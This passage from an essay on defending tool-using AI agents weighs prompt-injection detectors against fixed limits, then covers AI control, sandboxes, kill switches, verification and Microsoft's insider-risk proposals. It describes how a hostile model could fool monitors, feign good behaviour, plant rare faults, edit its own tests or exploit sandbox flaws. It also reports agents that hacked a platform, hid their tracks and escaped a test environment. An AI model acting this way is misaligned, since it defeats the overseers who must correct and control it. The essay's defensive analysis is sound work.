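The strongest reason to rely on detectors is that strict limits can make an agent useless. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, while DRIFT's injection remover cut attack success by more than half in the Amazon tests without making the agent less useful. Detectors can also catch lies in free text, which rules about tools usually can't. But some detectors do make agents less useful. PIGuard nearly halved task success in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

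Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* makes a related argument about jailbreaks. The company doubts that any developer can currently prevent all of them, and warns that recalling models over narrow ones would essentially stop new releases. It aims to make narrow jailbreaks the only ones that take little effort, and to catch the rest quickly. This policy is reasonable when a jailbreak causes little harm, but much riskier when a single answer could help someone kill many people.

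For an agent with tools, an operator can compare the cost of a limit with the loss it would prevent:

expected loss = n × q × L

where n is the number of attacks that get past the detector, q is the chance that each one succeeds, and L is the loss from a success. Take the five adaptive attacks in the invented example and suppose half succeed. If each success wastes $40 of someone's time, the expected loss is $100. A limit that cost $2,000 in lost work wouldn't be worth it. If each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is $125,000 and the limit is cheap.

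The calculation can mislead an operator who treats n as fixed. Google observes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so an agent that controls more money will attract more attackers and more capable ones. One successful text may also work on thousands of users' agents before anyone updates the detector. An operator might reasonably rely on a detector alone while an agent only summarizes public news, but adding a payment tool would increase both the number of attacks and the loss from each successful one.

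## When the agent's own model may be the adversary

An attacker who plants instructions in an email has to deceive the agent's model before the agent does any harm. But a model could also work against its operator without an outside attacker, for instance because training gave it goals its developer didn't intend. AI control refers to safety measures meant to hold even in that case. Researchers ask how much damage a model could do if it tried to cause harm, and limit that damage without first determining whether it is trying.

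A monitor may miss a hostile model's misbehavior because the model may have learned what the monitor looks for. Unlike an outside attacker, a hostile model is present in every session, can read everything in its context, and doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a malicious document. A long record of good behavior is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software, since a hostile model could behave well until it had more to gain.

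This argument does not assume that today's models are hostile. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it "a warning shot". An agent that hides its actions, for whatever reason, defeats any monitor that relies on the agent's own account of them.

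### Which designs still work

Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have private data and the power to change things, provided it reads nothing untrusted. A payroll agent that reads only the company's own records and emails payslips to staff passes, because no outsider can write to those records. If the model itself is suspect, however, the agent always has an untrusted component, and the rule permits only one of the other two properties. Willison's lethal trifecta is then reduced to two elements, private data and a way to send it out, and the payroll agent has both.

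Other designs hold up better, depending on whether they need the model's cooperation.

| Defense | What remains if the model is hostile |
|---|---|
| Sandbox with an outbound allowlist | The model can reach only the files and destinations inside the limit |
| Credential held by a separate tool | The model can misuse the permitted requests but can't copy the credential |
| Payment rule written by a person | The model can pay only the listed recipients, up to the limit for each call |
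| Refund rule that checks the order record | The refund has to match the record |
| Fence after an untrusted read | No protection before the read; the withdrawn tools stay unavailable after it |
| FIDES | Most limits on who receives secret data; little protection against harmful calls made before the agent reads anything untrusted |
| CaMeL | The policies on each call, but no assurance about the plan |
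| Progent, CapScope or AuthGraph, with the same model writing the policy | Only the limits that people wrote or approved |
| Claude Code's auto mode | No fixed limit on the actions that its classifier decides |

CaMeL trusts the model that writes the plan, so if that model is hostile, the plan may be harmful. CaMeL's interpreter still refuses any call that breaks a policy, but its labels for where data came from are less helpful. An account number that the planning model wrote into the program would normally count as trusted, whereas one copied from an email would not. Side channels also matter more, because a hostile planner can write them into the program on purpose.

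Dongol's fence theorem fails for a similar reason. It assumes that something trusted fixes the plan and that the model deviates only by obeying text it has read. Policies written by a model could still be used if they came from a different model that the operator had better reason to trust, but the operator would still need grounds for that trust.

Alhindi's test with a scripted attacker applies almost unchanged to a hostile model, because the kernel blocked forbidden calls whatever the reason for them. Such a model could do at least as much as the script, and it might do more, because a script tries only what its author thought of, while a capable model might find a flaw in the enforcement code. The models that escaped a test environment in July did so by exploiting such a flaw in its package proxy. A sandbox can therefore work without the model's good faith, but only if it has no flaw that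 the model can find and use.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The model can't run a tool call by itself, so an operator can stop an agent by having the harness refuse the next call. This works whether or not the model cooperates. The operator must also shut down the sandbox and revoke the credentials, because any programs the agent started, or other agents it gave work to, can otherwise keep running.

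A switch helps only after someone has a reason to use it. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute will make 600 in the half hour it might take a person to notice a problem. A fixed daily spending cap protects money better because it limits the loss even if nobody notices.

Making an agent's changes reversible gives people more time to catch harmful ones. If a coding agent can write only to its own branch of a project, the operator can discard the branch. If an agent edits customer records, the operator can restore yesterday's copy, as long as the agent had no permission to alter the backups. Neither measure can undo a data leak or recover a payment that the bank won't return.

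### When every action is allowed and the work is bad

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to write a program that imports invoices and schedules payments. The agent works in a sandbox with no network access and no credentials. It edits only the files and runs only the tests it is allowed to, so the monitor has no reason to refuse anything. The operator then installs the finished program on a live system, where it can reach the company's bank account. Any fault in the program, accidental or deliberate, can now affect that account, even though the agent itself never had access to it.

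The monitor couldn't have prevented this. It can decide whether the agent may change a file, but judging whether the new lines are correct requires understanding the program. Advice raises the same problem. An agent that recommends a supplier or reports that a contract contains no unusual terms has only written text, and that text may be deliberately misleading.

The operator can apply the earlier limits to the work as well as to the agent. For example, the operator could let the invoice program read invoices and propose payments, while a separate rule allows payments only to accounts in the company's register. A hidden fault could then delay a payment or propose a wrong amount, but it couldn't send money to an account outside the register.

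### What objective checks can cover

Some work has a right answer that ordinary code can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. A program can confirm that each proposed payment matches an approved invoice and that the total agrees with the ledger. A proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof, as it has for Dongol's theorem, so readers don't have to trust the theorem's author. They still have to read the theorem's statement and conditions, because if a hostile model wrote the statement too, the software might verify something true but useless.

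The checks must also come from somewhere the agent can't change. A coding agent that can edit the tests can make its own program pass.

Tests are weaker against a deliberate fault than against an accidental one. By the formula for repeated attack attempts, 1,000 random tests would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding an ordinary bug that affects 1% of inputs. Someone who planted a fault could make it much rarer. If it affected one input in a billion, the same tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A proof covers every input, but it requires an exact statement of what the program should do, which nobody has written for most business software.

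A person can try to reproduce a security flaw that an agent reports. But if the agent says it searched and found none, the operator can't tell whether the search was careful or token without having someone else search again, or planting known flaws and counting how many the agent reports. This second method only measures how the agent treats flaws similar to the planted ones. There is no objective check for matters of judgment, such as whether a summary is fair or a business strategy is wise, so the operator needs someone who knows the subject to read the original material.

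### Microsoft's code and the insider-risk argument

Microsoft has proposed rules for a model's behavior and has separately argued for controls that don't depend on that behavior. The rules are in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it published on September 14, 2026 for the models it builds itself. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the code's overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI.

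Microsoft's draft code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown by authorized people. It also covers much of what earlier designs try to enforce. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models must stay within the bounds operators set and not expand their own goals, and that web pages and other outside content must not change the core rules. Any agent to which a model delegates work must operate under limits at least as strict and honor instructions to shut down. Models must also keep their reasoning visible. According to BNN Bloomberg, any violation of the code would count as a failure, which is meant to discourage models from taking dangerous steps to finish a task.

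These are sensible goals for training, but a rule about how a model should behave protects an operator only as far as the training works, and in a hostile model, by definition, it hasn't worked. A model that accepts shutdown is safer than one that resists, but the operator should still have a switch that works on both. The code is also still a draft, which Microsoft opened to six weeks of public comment and had not yet used in training. Microsoft plans to publish a revision near the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

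In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 10, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues for outside controls on models. He asks how a company should contain a model, leaving aside whether its goals are sound. Nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data or weights the way engineers can trace conventional software's behavior to particular lines of code. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella concludes that companies should treat models like powerful employees, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. His aim is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

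In practice, that means putting the controls on access and actions outside the model. Nadella traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, which matches Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The essay also asks for:

- records of every meaningful action that people can read and the model can't alter
- tests of the whole system, including attacks and failures
- an authorized person who can stop a model in the middle of a task
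- prompt disclosure to those affected when a system fails

Nadella calls readable reasoning non-negotiable but doesn't consider it dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful. Nadella also thinks using models to check each other can help, but that a company may end up with one opaque model watching another, or "nested black boxes". So no model should verify its own work, and an important outcome shouldn't depend on a single model.

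Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, notes that Nadella's argument covers both closed and open-weight models, and that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the case in Sydney in November and said that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely, a business adviser, compares this to a bank, where even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account.

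The comparison with employees fails when two approvers are copies of the same model. Banks often require two people to approve a large transfer. If each has a 1% chance of being dishonest, and the two are unrelated, both will be dishonest in one case in 10,000. Two copies of a model are not independent. If training made one hostile, it probably made the other hostile too, so the chance that both are hostile could stay near 1%. Using models from different developers should help, but they may not be fully independent if the developers train on similar data.

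Nadella's essay makes an argument but contains no measurements. Microsoft also sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would profit if companies agreed with it. But the essay's central claim is hard to dispute, because limits placed outside the model give a company some protection whether the trouble comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims.

In their formal policies, developers have begun to treat the model itself as a source of risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists advanced autonomy and loss of control among its capability thresholds, along with weapons and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers guards against people who would misuse the model, but a vetted customer who gives the model broad access must still trust or contain it.

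### The cost for longer work

The main objection to strict limits is that they make agents less useful, increasingly so as agents take on longer tasks. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of needing a permission that the operator didn't foresee. A 10-step task would finish without interruption about 90% of the time, but a 500-step task would do so less than 1% of the time. The operator has to grant more permissions in advance, answer more requests or accept more unfinished work. A company that contains its agents may also lose business to one that doesn't, at least until an uncontained agent causes a problem.

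Operators can avoid much of this by leaving the agent free inside a sandbox and checking only what comes out. A coding agent can then work for a day on a copy of the project, installing software from an approved internal collection and making mistakes, without anyone having to approve individual steps. This suits long tasks much better than a rule for every call, and it doesn't rely on the model's good faith while it works.

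Someone still has to decide at the end whether to use what the agent produced. A day's work may be thousands of lines of code, and approving it after a quick look provides little protection. An operator who can't review that much code can still run the program with few permissions, but some programs need broad ones. A payroll system has to read everyone's salary and send money, so the operator has to either pay for a careful review or not let the agent write it.
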